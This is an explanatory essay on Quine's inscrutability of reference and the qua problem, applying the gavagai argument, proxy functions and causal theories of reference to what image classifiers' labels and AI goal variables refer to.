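# Inscrutability of reference and the qua problem for machine concepts

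## What does it mean to ask what a machine's concept refers to?

The inscrutability of reference is the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine's (1908–2000) thesis that nothing speakers say or do settles which things in the world their words are about. Quine introduced it in 1960 with a story about a field linguist working on a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". He checks the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when none is. But the speaker would give the same answers if "gavagai" were a word for brief stages in a rabbit's life, or for attached parts of a rabbit, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at those.

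Now suppose an image classifier takes the speaker's place. This is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Engineers train it on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until the scores match the labels. If one label is "rabbit" and the training has gone well, an engineer who wants to know what the classifier has learned does roughly what the linguist did, presenting one scene after another and reading off a yes or no each time. The engineer has an advantage, since anyone with the file can read every number in the classifier. But the linguist can hope to ask, eventually, "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", and a classifier that only scores photographs has no output that could count as an answer.

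### Labels, representations and goals

Here, a concept is whatever a person or system uses to sort things or to pursue them. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the things in the world it is about. The extension of a concept is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. A candidate referent is something a concept could be about, given the evidence so far. The candidates can change with new evidence. For example, one more photograph may rule out snow.

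"Machine concept" can mean three things. The most obvious is a class label. Naming the label "rabbit" doesn't establish that it refers to rabbits, because the engineers could have named it "class 17" without changing the scores.

A machine concept can also be an internal representation, a pattern of activity inside the network. Researchers often look for these with a second classifier. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) describes a tool called the concept activation vector. To test whether a network registers stripes, a designer trains a linear classifier on the activity of neurons in one layer and checks whether it can pick out the striped inputs. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) uses a second network, an "observer model", which predicts a property of the input from snapshots of the first network's activity. Both tools learn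 from labelled examples, so any doubt about what a label such as "stripes" refers to also applies to the tool.

Finally, there is the goal variable, the quantity that a system acts to increase. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the stock example of a machine built to maximise paperclips. Its goal variable is the number of paperclips in the world, so its model of the world has to contain something that stands for paperclips. The essay acknowledges that we know very little about what it would take for the model to refer to paperclips at all.

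Rabbits, rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts are co-present candidates for reference, meaning that wherever one is present, so are the others. People often call them "coextensive", but only loosely, because coextensive terms are true of the same things, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are. No rabbit-stage is a rabbit, since a rabbit lives for years and a rabbit-stage lasts only a moment, and no undetached hind leg is a rabbit either.

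The slip is easy to make because the linguist's question and the classifier's score both concern a whole scene. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) distinguished the sentence "There's a rabbit" from the term "rabbit" in it. Sensory stimulation governs the sentence, but the term can still be interpreted as referring to different things. A classifier's output is much more like the sentence than the term. Someone who knows exactly which photographs get a yes knows when the sentence holds, but doesn't yet know which objects in those photographs the concept is true of.

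### Three ways for candidates to coincide

Some candidate referents coincide only in the training data. The standard example is a classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow. The label "wolf" fits the snowy backgrounds as well as it fits the wolves. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite this as a case where a system learned "wolf" as a label for the snow.

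In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, an article on language games and black-box algorithms, Demichelis (2024) treats the wolf classifier as a case of the inscrutability of reference. He likens Quine's linguist both to engineers trying to make out what the machine designates and to the machine itself, which has to work out from examples what people mean by "wolf". He uses the comparison to support his wider argument that complete explanation of such systems is a vain hope.

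The wolf case is poor support for that. Demichelis himself says that the confusion may last "without other elements to indicate otherwise", and such elements are easy to get, for example by photographing a wolf on grass. The table shows how a classifier would classify two new photographs if its label "wolf" were about each candidate in turn and it made no mistakes.

| What "wolf" is about | Wolf on grass | Snow with no wolf |
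|---|---|---|
| Wolves | yes | no |
| Snow | no | yes |
| Wolves together with snow | no | no |
| Wolves or snow, either one | yes | yes |
| Wolf-stages | yes | no |
| Undetached wolf parts | yes | no |

Two photographs are enough to separate wolves, snow and the two combinations, because each produces a different pair of answers. Wolf-stages and undetached wolf parts produce the same pair as wolves, and more photographs would not help, because every photograph of a wolf also shows a stage of the wolf and undetached parts of it. Wolves and snow, by contrast, appeared together only because of who took the pictures and where.

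Even when further examples can separate attributes that have coincided so far, finding the right examples can take some work. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) presents a test of this problem for vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The paper treats a concept as a set of visual attributes, and an image contains the concept if it shows all of them. One positive example with $n$ attributes then leaves $2^n - 1$ candidates, one for each non-empty combination. A negative example rules out a candidate only if it shows every attribute in that candidate. Suppose a positive example has a certain shape, texture and pattern, which gives seven candidates. A negative example with the same texture and pattern but a different shape rules out three of them: texture alone, pattern alone, and the two together. The remaining four all include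 shape. Narrowing them to shape alone requires either another positive example, with a different texture and pattern, or an assumption that a single attribute defines the concept. The paper makes that assumption for its computer-generated images.

When the prompt spelled out the assumption and the three categories of attribute, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886 on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and on negative images. Guessing scores 0.5. The best open-weight model in the comparison scored 0.671. So current systems still make errors here, even though they are given the evidence they need.

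The benchmark counts a set of examples as sufficient when all the remaining candidates give the same classification of the images in question, even if several remain. "Rabbit", "rabbit-stage" and "undetached rabbit part" always apply to the same images, so by this standard there is no ambiguity among them to resolve. The benchmark takes its name from Quine's problem but omits the hard part, which is reasonable because no score on images could distinguish these candidates.

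The same mixing appears in older work on machine learning. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists what the linguist might take "gavagai" to mean: rabbits, animals, white things, that specific rabbit, or undetached parts of rabbits. Further observation can rule out white things if speakers also use the word for a brown rabbit, animals if they don't use it for a fox, and the specific rabbit if they use it for a second one. Only undetached parts can't be ruled out this way. Demichelis's own list has the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers, its head, and the animal in a particular position, and a suitable photograph could rule out any of these. For example, a photograph of a rabbit with its head down a burrow shows no ears, but it still shows some undetached part of the rabbit, so it can't rule out that more general candidate. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014)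 seems to have Quine right. On its reading, he cared less about how many meanings a word might have than that some of them always apply to the same stimuli as the true one, so no series of observations could tell them apart.

The most drastic way for candidates to coincide leaves the truth of every sentence as it was. Quine's example is a cat called Tabitha. Let the name "Tabitha" stand for the whole cosmos minus the cat. That sounds like a plain mistake, and it would be one if nothing else changed. But suppose everything else changes to match. A proxy function $f$ pairs each object with another object, never using the same one twice; here it pairs each body with the rest of the universe. Every predicate then shifts along with it. "Is asleep" used to be true of whatever was sleeping, and is now true of the cosmos minus whatever is sleeping. In symbols, the old predicate $P$ gives way to a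 new one, $P^*$, such that

$$P^*(f(x)) \text{ holds exactly when } P(x) \text{ holds,}$$

and relations between two or more things shift in the same way. "Tabitha is asleep" is now about a very large object with a cat-shaped hole in it, and it is true on exactly the occasions when it was true before. Philosophers can do this to a whole language at once, and the result is a compensated reinterpretation.

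This differs from the case of rabbits and their parts in two ways. The cosmos minus a given rabbit is not co-present with the rabbit, since it takes up most of any scene whether the rabbit is there or not. The reinterpretation only works because "is here" has shifted too. And counting gives no purchase on it. As $f$ never uses an object twice, three cats have three complements. Stages and parts look more exposed on that side, because a minute spent watching one rabbit takes in one rabbit and a great many rabbit-stages, so a question about how many gavagai there are ought to get a different answer. (Quine thought that a translator could get round even this, by reinterpreting "same" and "one" along with "gavagai".)

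More data cannot rule out a compensated reinterpretation, because each new sentence is converted in the same way as the old ones. Asking the speaker directly cannot rule it out either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* gives the example of asking a speaker whether she means the family dog or its complement in space and time, and explains that her answer can be reinterpreted like everything else she says.

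### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Suppose someone trains the wolf classifier, never tests it on a wolf on grass, and deletes its weights. Nobody will ever find out whether its label tracked wolves or snow. There was still an answer, because the weights determined what score a wolf on grass would have received.

Keeping the file does not help in the same way when the candidates are rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. The engineer can work out the score for any photograph, but the scores fit both candidates. We would need another premise to conclude that there is no fact about which one the concept refers to.

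George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, separates underdetermination, where the evidence fails to settle some hidden fact, from indeterminacy, where there is no fact to settle. Quine was a realist about hidden facts in nature. He held that the world either fits a clear hypothesis or doesn't, whatever anyone manages to observe. If reference were a natural relation like fatherhood, then two equally good hypotheses about what "gavagai" refers to would show only that the linguist can't tell which is true. Quine gets to indeterminacy from the premise that reference is not such a relation. For him, to say that "gavagai" denotes rabbits is to choose a translation manual that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit". If several manuals fit all the behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. As George remarks, Quine assumes this view of reference more than he defends it, and a reader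 who rejects it can accept everything about the photographs and still hold that there is a fact about what the word refers to.

Quine thought we could still state the problem of inscrutable reference in our own words, because within one's own language it is trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. George quotes him as saying that "Inscrutability of reference emerges only in translation". On this view, asking what a machine's concept refers to means asking which of our words to translate it by, and more than one answer may be correct. Quine still expected the linguist to write down "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he calls the preference for whole, enduring objects the linguist's "own imposition, toward settling what is objectively indeterminate", though he added that he would recommend no other preference.

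For someone who thinks reference is a real relation, the question is instead which things the concept stands in that relation to, and answering it requires an account of the relation. That account might appeal to causes or to something in the machine's inner structure. Quine's standard for what counts as a fact is a little broader than his talk of behaviour suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he said that there is no fact about whether some attributions of belief are correct, he meant that no test would have supplied evidence and that nothing in the person's nervous system would settle the matter. If we apply that standard to a classifier, the relevant facts include the numbers inside it as well as its scores.

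These questions about reference may not matter for a program that sorts holiday photographs, once it no longer mistakes snow for wolves. But Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. A system that acts to produce more of whatever its goal variable refers to might also act differently depending on whether that is rabbits or rabbit parts.

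## How does Quine's gavagai argument work, and has it been answered?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating a language unlike any he knows, without an interpreter or a dictionary. The linguist can observe only what reaches the speaker's senses and what the speaker then says and does. Quine called this task radical translation.

The linguist has to work out even which words mean "yes" and "no". Suppose the speaker answers "Gavagai?" sometimes with "evet" and sometimes with "yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him and see which word he answers with. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so if the answer is usually "evet", then "evet" probably means "yes". If that guess is wrong, later translations will go badly, and the linguist can swap the two meanings.

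### From sentences to terms

Once the linguist can recognize "yes" and "no", he can collect what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. For one speaker at one time, this is the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light falling on the eyes over a short period. Quine used patterns of light rather than the rabbits themselves because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same "yes".

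A stimulation $\sigma$ "prompts" assent to a sentence $S$, in the exact sense used here, if the speaker would dissent from $S$ after some other stimulation $\sigma'$ and then assent when given $\sigma$ and asked again. Requiring this change of answer excludes agreement that $\sigma$ did not produce. For example, a speaker may assent all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever he is looking at.

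An image classifier's label "rabbit" has something like a stimulus meaning, which consists of the photographs the classifier would score as "rabbit" and those it would score as something else.

As whole sentences, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have about the same stimulus meaning. Quine regarded that as an ordinary hypothesis, which the linguist could test and get wrong. But a match between the sentences doesn't settle what the term "gavagai" is true of. Besides rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts, Quine listed two other candidates that fit the stimulus meaning just as well. "Gavagai" could name the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object made up of every rabbit. Or it could name rabbithood, an abstract property that is present wherever a rabbit is. So the evidence leaves open even whether "gavagai" is true of many things or names just one, and whether that one thing is concrete or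 abstract.

### Asking about "the same gavagai"

One act of pointing can't distinguish a rabbit from its stages and parts, but two might. Suppose the linguist points at a rabbit's ear and then, a minute later, at its foot. He has pointed twice at one rabbit, but at two different parts and two different stages. If he could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", the answer ought to help him tell whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts or stages.

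The linguist needs the speaker's word for "same" to find out whether he has pointed at one thing or at two. Quine accepted that animals can show without language which things they treat as the same, in the sense of similar. If an animal has learned to respond to one thing, its responses to other things are good evidence of what it finds similar. But similarity doesn't settle how many things the linguist has pointed at, because two stages of one rabbit can look exactly alike and still be two stages.

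That word needs translating too, along with the language's other devices of individuation, which are whatever it uses as plurals, articles, pronouns and numerals. The linguist can't check these one at a time against what is in view, as he did with "Gavagai". He has to guess at them together, looking for a set of guesses that makes sense of the speaker's sentences. Quine called such guesses analytical hypotheses. If the linguist translates some phrase as "are the same", he will conclude from the speaker's answers that gavagais are rabbits, but if he translates it as "are stages of the same animal", he will conclude from the same answers that gavagais are rabbit-stages.

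### One conversation under three readings

To see how the adjustment works, suppose a brown rabbit is sitting by a path. The linguist points at its ear, waits a minute, points at its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. A grey rabbit then arrives, and the linguist repeats the question, pointing at the brown rabbit and then the grey one. The speaker says no. Finally, the linguist asks how many gavagai there have been by the path, and the speaker says two.

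If the words for "same" and "two" work as they do in English, each candidate predicts a set of answers:

| Question | Rabbits | Rabbit-stages | Undetached parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ear, then brown foot a minute later: same gavagai? | yes | no | no |
| Brown rabbit, then grey rabbit: same gavagai? | no | no | no |
| How many gavagai have there been? | two | a great many | a great many |

At face value, the conversation rules out stages and parts. But suppose the linguist translates the other words differently as well:

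| If "gavagai" is true of | "x is the same gavagai as y" means | "there have been two gavagai" means |
|---|---|---|
| rabbits | x is y | there have been two rabbits |
| rabbit-stages | x and y are stages of one rabbit | there have been stages of two rabbits |
| undetached parts | x and y are parts of one rabbit | there have been parts of two rabbits |

The speaker's answers are now correct on every line. The answer to the first question is yes because the ear and the foot belong to one rabbit, even though they are different parts at different times. The answer about the brown and grey rabbits is no because they share no stages or parts.

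The counting answer may look like a trick, since it seems to count rabbits while pretending to count something else. But it follows from the new meaning of "same", because counting already depends on sameness. There are two rabbits by the path if there is a rabbit, and another that is not the same one, and every rabbit there is the same as one of those. Write $G$ for "is a gavagai" and $R$ for "is the same gavagai as". Then "there are exactly two gavagai" comes to

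$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(Gx \wedge Gy \wedge \neg R(x,y) \wedge \forall z\,(Gz \rightarrow R(z,x) \vee R(z,y))\big).$$

Now let $G$ be true of rabbit-stages, and let $R$ hold between stages of the same rabbit. Any stage of the brown rabbit and any stage of the grey one belong to different rabbits, and every other stage by the path belongs to the same rabbit as one of those two stages. So the formula is true, and the answer is two, however many stages there are. The same reasoning works for rabbit parts.

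Pronouns need similar treatment. No rabbit-stage lasts long enough to run and then sit down, so if the speaker says that a gavagai was running and now it is sitting, the linguist has to translate "it" as "a later stage of the same rabbit".

Quine thought his argument held even for someone who grew up with both languages, who might seem simply to know that "gavagai" means "rabbit". He accepted that a bilingual has a way of matching the two languages, and that this is somehow in the bilingual's nerves. But he argued that another bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language in exactly the same way, so that the two would differ only when they translated. Looking inside a bilingual's head might therefore tell us how he translates, but not that his translation is the only correct one.

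The argument has a gap, though, because Quine never wrote out a full translation manual for rabbit-stages or for undetached parts. He explained that this would mean redoing the whole translation, and wrote that the linguist could "doubtless" make the further changes. Three questions by a path don't show that the linguist could. The same words for "same" and "it" also appear in sentences about huts and rivers, and "gavagai" has to combine with the words for "white" and "ear", so an adjustment that fixes the translation of one sentence can break the translation of another.

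### Proxy functions and permutations

Another of Quine's arguments, in "Ontological Relativity" (1968), leaves no such gap. It uses a proxy function, such as the one that mapped the cat Tabitha to the universe without her, to specify all the changes at once.

An example with three objects shows why the recipe always works. Suppose a language has names for the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, and one predicate, "is a star". Let $f$ send the Sun to the Moon, the Moon to the Earth and the Earth to the Sun.

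| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Earth |
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Sun |
| "is a star" | true of the Sun only | true of the Moon only |

On the new interpretation, "The Sun is a star" is about the Moon, and it is true because "is a star" now applies only to the Moon. "The Moon is a star" is about the Earth, and "The Earth is a star" is about the Sun, so both are false. All three sentences have kept their truth values.

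The infinitely many longer sentences are no harder to check. A simple sentence that applies the predicate to a name keeps its truth value, because the new predicate is true of $f(x)$ exactly when the old one was true of $x$. "The Sun is the Moon" stays false, because $f$ never sends two objects to the same object. (If $f$ sent both the Moon and the Earth to the Sun, "The Moon is the Earth" would become true, which is why a proxy function has to be one-to-one.) Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, so they don't change either. "Something is a star" also keeps its truth value. If an object $x$ made it true before, $f(x)$ makes it true now, and any object that makes it true now is $f(x)$ for some $x$ that made it true before. Every sentence in the language is built up in these ways, including "exactly one thing is a star", so every sentence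 keeps its truth value.

When the proxies are not among the original objects, as with the universe minus a cat, words like "something" and "everything" have to range over the proxies instead. "Same" still means identity, whereas the stage and part readings depend on changing its meaning.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that the new interpretation also can't be ruled out by asking what would have been true if things had gone differently. It applies the same kind of shuffle to every possible situation. Suppose both the Sun and the Earth had been stars. The usual predicate "is a star" would then have been true of the Sun and the Earth, so the reinterpreted predicate is true of the Moon and the Sun in that situation. "The Earth is a star", which is about the Sun on the new interpretation, is therefore still true there. In Putnam's own example,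 "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation, although in the actual world the reinterpreted "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. So the truth values of whole sentences, even across all possible situations, are not enough to fix what words refer to.

### What the argument does not show about sentences

This thesis is easy to confuse with another, the main one in *Word and Object*. Quine claimed there that two translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same foreign sentence into two English sentences that are not equivalent in any sense. One might even be true and the other false, as long as no stimulation would encourage assent to either.

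A permutation can't give an example of this, because it never changes a sentence's truth value. Quine didn't offer a worked example, and said he was trying to make the thesis plausible. He also held that the more directly a sentence depends on what is in view, as "Gavagai" does, the less its translations can diverge. A reader could accept the argument about the Sun and the Moon and still doubt that sentences have rival translations of this kind.

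Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that the thesis about reference concerns only what words designate, not what a particular speaker uses them to pick out on some occasion. He adds that "inscrutability" is a misleading word for it, as Quine himself acknowledged, because it suggests that there is a hidden fact.

### Can "gavagai" be true of rabbit-stages?

The best-known replies to Quine try to show that the stage and part readings fail, and don't address permutations. These replies were long hard to judge because nobody had spelled out the readings in detail. To spell them out, Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, wrote three formal theories for a fragment of English with names, quantifiers, tense, and talk of what is possible. All three assume that things extend through time as well as space.

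In what he calls worm theory, "rabbit" is true of a whole rabbit, which consists of all its stages from birth to death. Such a rabbit is running at a given time if its stage at that time is running. In stage theory, "rabbit" is true of each momentary stage. Stages of the same rabbit stand in a relation that Williams calls temporal counterparthood, and the theory uses it to handle tense:

"At time $t$, $n$ is $F$" is true if and only if some temporal counterpart of $n$ that exists at $t$ is $F$.

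So if "Mopsy" names a present rabbit-stage, "Mopsy was running" is true when that stage has an earlier counterpart that is running.

Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that interpreting "rabbit" as referring to rabbit stages cannot account for tense. As Williams reports the objection, either everything true of one stage of a rabbit would be true of all its stages, or "a rabbit was running" could be true when the rabbit no longer exists. Crispin Wright and Mark Richard both replied in 1997, in effect, that the sentence is ambiguous. It can mean that there is a rabbit now which was running earlier. On the stage reading, this requires a present stage with a running counterpart in the past, so a dead rabbit can't make it true. The sentence can also mean that at some past time a rabbit was running, which can be true after the rabbit has died on any view of what "rabbit" refers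 to. Williams finds the reply convincing, and it's hard to see how Evans could answer it.

Other kinds of sentence about time are harder for stage theory. The truth of "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" seems to depend on a whole stretch of time during which he read the book. What he was doing at any one instant isn't enough, since he could have finished the last page yesterday but read the rest last month. Williams concedes that stage theory, as he first states it, can't account for this, and he amends it so that a predicate like "read *War and Peace*" applies to a stage relative to an interval. The amendment doesn't affect Quine's argument, which is about the word "rabbit", because "is a rabbit" is still true of stages.

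Counting also poses a problem. If Mopsy spends all Tuesday in a hutch, infinitely many momentary stages have been in it, but only one rabbit. As with the path, Williams counts two stages as one rabbit when they are counterparts. He tests this on a harder case, in which someone destroys a rabbit called Flopsy early on Tuesday, and Mopsy later comes into existence and takes her place. The count should be two, even though the hutch never held more than one rabbit at a time. His method gives two because no stage of Flopsy is a counterpart of a stage of Mopsy.

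The method gives a strange result if a rabbit splits in two like an amoeba. The stages before the split are counterparts of the stages on both sides, but stages on one side are not counterparts of stages on the other. So "There was exactly one rabbit in the hutch" and "there were exactly two" can both be true, depending on how we spell out "exactly one". Williams rather likes this result, as a fair picture of how confusing such a case would be. Worm theory can give a similar result, so the case doesn't clearly count against stages.

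Stage theory is more complicated than worm theory because it needs the counterpart relation, which could be another objection to it. But the relation may only make explicit something that worm theorists also need. Anyone who thinks that rabbits last through time and have stages needs some account of which stages belong together, and Williams uses the counterpart relation to express that.

### Can it be true of undetached parts?

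The corresponding theory for parts uses pointlike parts of rabbits, which Williams calls dots. "Rabbit" is true of every dot in a rabbit, and dots in the same rabbit are positional counterparts of one another. (Quine's undetached parts could be of any size. Williams thinks that one could extend the theory to cover those, but doesn't do it.)

Evans's objection here was about adjectives. If "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts, what is the word for "white" true of? There are three obvious answers, and none of them works:

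- If it is true of white things and nothing else, then a brown rabbit with a white foot is enough to make "there is a white gavagai" true, because the foot is white and is an undetached rabbit part.
- If it is true of the parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit causes no trouble, but "white house" goes wrong.
- If it is true of the parts of any white thing, "white house" is fine again. But the foot is a white thing, so its parts count as white, and the brown rabbit is back.

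The fault is easy to see in sentences with negation. Asked about the brown rabbit with a white foot, a speaker will accept "There is a gavagai that isn't white" and reject "There is a white gavagai." But if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts and "white" applies to white parts, both sentences are true, because the rabbit's back is brown and its foot is white.

Wright's suggested solution was to treat words like "white" as indexical, so that what they apply to depends on the context, as with "here". Williams builds this idea into his theory. A dot counts as white if the whole made up of that dot and its positional counterparts has a white outer surface. Its counterparts depend on what is being discussed. When the subject is rabbits, the counterparts of a dot in the white foot are all the other dots in the rabbit. Together they make up a mostly brown animal, so the dot isn't white. When the subject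 is feet, its counterparts are the other dots in the foot, so the dot is white. With this change, both of the speaker's answers about the brown rabbit are correct.

As a result, almost every adjective depends on context in this way. Some philosophers had already accepted something very similar for reasons unrelated to Quine, though it may sound desperate. Suppose that a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from a lump of clay that is millions of years old. Theodore Sider thinks that ordinary objects are stages, so on his view the statue and the lump are now the same stage. Whether that stage is 35 or millions of years old depends on which of two counterpart relations the conversation has made relevant, the one for statues or the one for lumps of clay. If that is acceptable for words about age, it isn't obvious why it should be unacceptable for words about colour.

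Jerry Fodor's objection, in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), is harder to answer. He considered a language with words for both "rabbit" and "ear". Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, but an undetached part of a rabbit's ear is also an undetached part of the rabbit. So if "rabbit" and "ear" were true of undetached parts, "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true, though no competent speaker would accept it.

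Quine could not reinterpret "and" as freely as he could reinterpret "same". In *Word and Object* he held that assent and dissent settle which expression means "and". It is the one that forms compounds to which speakers assent exactly when they would assent to each half. So he couldn't just translate "and" differently when it joins whole sentences. He could still try changing what it takes for one thing to be "both", but then he would have to explain how that change works everywhere else.

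Williams tries making nouns depend on context as well. A dot then counts as a rabbit only if it and its counterparts make up a rabbit, and when the subject is ears they don't. This keeps Fodor's sentence false as long as the context doesn't change. But contexts can shift in the middle of a sentence, and Williams has already relied on such a shift to let someone say that the statue is 35 years old and the clay millions. He can't explain why the context shouldn't also shift between "rabbit" and "ear". Suppose someone tugs at the white ear of a mostly black rabbit and says that this is a white ear, but also a mostly black rabbit. We would take the remark as a joke, but on the dot theory it could be literally true.

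Fodor's similar argument against stages fails. He thought it worked because a slice of time that includes a rabbit normally includes its ears too. But a stage of an ear is part of a stage of a rabbit, and a part of something need not be that thing, just as a roof is not a house. The nearest equivalent for stages is "something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which most people would readily accept.

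So the objections work better against undetached parts than against rabbit-stages. Taking "rabbit" to refer to undetached rabbit parts fits most of what people say, but it fails on the ordinary sentence "nothing is both a rabbit and an ear". Taking it to refer to rabbit-stages passes every test Williams applies, except perhaps in some very odd contexts. He doesn't treat this as conclusive, since his theories cover only a fragment of English and someone may yet find a sentence that stages can't handle. Insisting that rabbits are not made of stages and that our words refer to the lasting animal doesn't help, because anyone who accepts that stages exist still has to explain why "rabbit" isn't true of them.

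All of these objections rely on sentences that combine words, count things or track them over time. A classifier that gives a photograph separate scores for "rabbit", "white" and "ear" does not evaluate the sentence "something is both a rabbit and an ear". So Fodor's objection, the best one available against undetached parts, does not rule them out as the referent of the classifier's "rabbit" label.

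### Why permutations need a different reply

Evans and Fodor looked for sentences that a strange interpretation would get wrong. This strategy fails against a permutation, because its construction guarantees that there are no such sentences. In the earlier example of rabbits and ears, a proxy function sends the rabbits to one set of objects and the ears to another. Because it never sends two objects to the same place, the two sets have no members in common, and "something is both a rabbit and an ear" stays false. Sentences about white rabbits also keep their truth values, because the things that are both "white" and "rabbits" in the new sense are exactly the things to which the function sent the white rabbits.

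A reply to the permutation argument therefore has to deny that an interpretation is correct whenever it makes the right sentences true. The usual suggestion is that a word can refer only to something with a suitable causal connection to its use. People who use the name "London" have had dealings with London or learned the name from others who had. They have no such connection with the star Betelgeuse, so an interpretation on which "London" refers to Betelgeuse is wrong, even if it makes all the right sentences true. As Williams notes, anyone who thinks reference is inscrutable to this extreme degree has to give up any substantial causal constraint or find a way around it.

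Putnam tried to find a way round it. A causal theory of reference is just more theory, he argued: it consists of more sentences, and a permutation will keep those true as well by giving "cause" a new meaning along with everything else. This is too quick. The constraint was that there must be a causal connection between London and the use of its name, and changing what the word "cause" refers to does nothing to connect anyone with Betelgeuse. (David Lewis made this reply, although his own answer to Putnam relied on the naturalness of referents and not on causes.)

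Causes help much less with the candidates Quine started from. When a rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai", the rabbit helps cause the remark, but so do the stage of the rabbit passing at the time and the parts of it that reflect light into the speaker's eyes. As Williams points out, the stage and part readings don't openly violate any causal constraint, so a causal theory that rules out Betelgeuse still has to explain why "gavagai" refers to rabbits.

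## What is the qua problem, and can causes settle it?

Saul Kripke set out the causal theory of reference in lectures in 1970, and Michael Devitt later developed it. On this theory, a speaker who can perceive a thing introduces a word for it in a grounding, which Kripke called a baptism. Other people then borrow the word from that speaker, and still others borrow it from them, so someone who has never seen an echidna can talk about echidnas. Reinikainen (2024) adds in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* that borrowers of most words don't need to have a true description of the thing or remember who they got the word from.

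On this theory, people can refer to something even if they know little about it or are wrong about it. Papic's *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* repeats Kripke's example of someone who thinks that Albert Einstein invented the nuclear bomb and believes nothing else about him. That person is still referring to Einstein, since otherwise the belief would not be a mistake about him. Kripke thought the same could happen with kinds. If cats turned out to be demons that a magician had planted among us, he was inclined to say that cats are demons rather than that there are no cats. The theory also attracts philosophers who hope to explain meaning in physical terms, because causes are part of the physical world, whereas a description already has a meaning that needs explaining.

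A language model gets its words from people, so reference borrowing may matter a great deal for its words. But a word needs a reference before anyone can borrow it, and the qua problem arises in grounding, when that reference is fixed.

### What a grounding leaves open

Suppose a traveller sees an echidna for the first time, points at it and says "echidna". What makes this word refer to the animal as an echidna, rather than as something else it also is? Kim Sterelny named this the qua problem in "Natural Kind Terms" (1983), "qua" being Latin for "as".

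Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, finds the problem at three points in Sterelny's paper. First, the traveller might have named either this one animal, as people name pets, or a property or kind that it shares with others.

If the traveller named an individual, it isn't obvious which one. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) discusses Devitt's favourite example, a cat called Nana. Someone could name Nana after seeing only her head for a second or two as she peered round a corner, and the name would still refer to the whole cat. Similarly, people named the whole Moon long before anyone saw its far side.

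If the traveller named a kind, we still have to say which one, because the animal belongs to many. Devitt and Sterelny point out that an echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. Even if we know that the word applies at the level of echidnas rather than a broader kind, we can still ask whether it is true of whole echidnas, echidna-stages or undetached echidna parts.

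Devitt allows a term to have many groundings, which helps with some of this. If the traveller uses the word again for a second echidna, it probably isn't a pet name. If the traveller refuses to use it for a platypus, the other sort of monotreme, it doesn't mean "monotreme". But an echidna's stages and parts are present whenever the echidna is, so further groundings never distinguish the animal from them.

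Unlike Quine, Devitt and Sterelny don't doubt that there is a fact about what such words refer to. They raise the problem because speakers can name a mountain or just its north face, and a painter or just a period of the painter's life. So something must determine which of these a name refers to, and a causal theorist should be able to say what it is.

### Adding a description

Devitt and Sterelny's own answer, in *Language and Reality*, combines causes and descriptions. The person who grounds a term must think of whatever is causing the experience under some general term, such as "animal". This description only has to specify what sort of thing the speaker is naming, because causal contact mostly determines that the new term refers to echidnas in particular. Speakers who borrow the term don't need the right description at all, which is why people who thought whales were fish could still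 talk about whales.

The general term has to be informative enough. As Reinikainen says, "that thing" rules out nothing, since a tiger's stripes are a thing too. "That animal" seems to rule out the stripes and the tail, but it doesn't settle the level of classification, because echidnas, monotremes and mammals are all animals. To settle that, the speaker would need something like "that animal species".

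To settle whether a term refers to a whole thing or a part of it, the speaker needs a sortal, a concept that determines what counts as one thing of a kind and what counts as the same one again. Kripke credits Peter Geach with an early version of this idea, that someone who names Nixon by pointing at him has to mean "that man", since otherwise the name could belong to his nose or to a brief stage of his life. Amie Thomasson generalizes the idea in *Ordinary Objects* (2007), arguing that whoever grounds a term must associate it with at least a rough category of thing, which determines when the term applies and when it applies to the same thing again.

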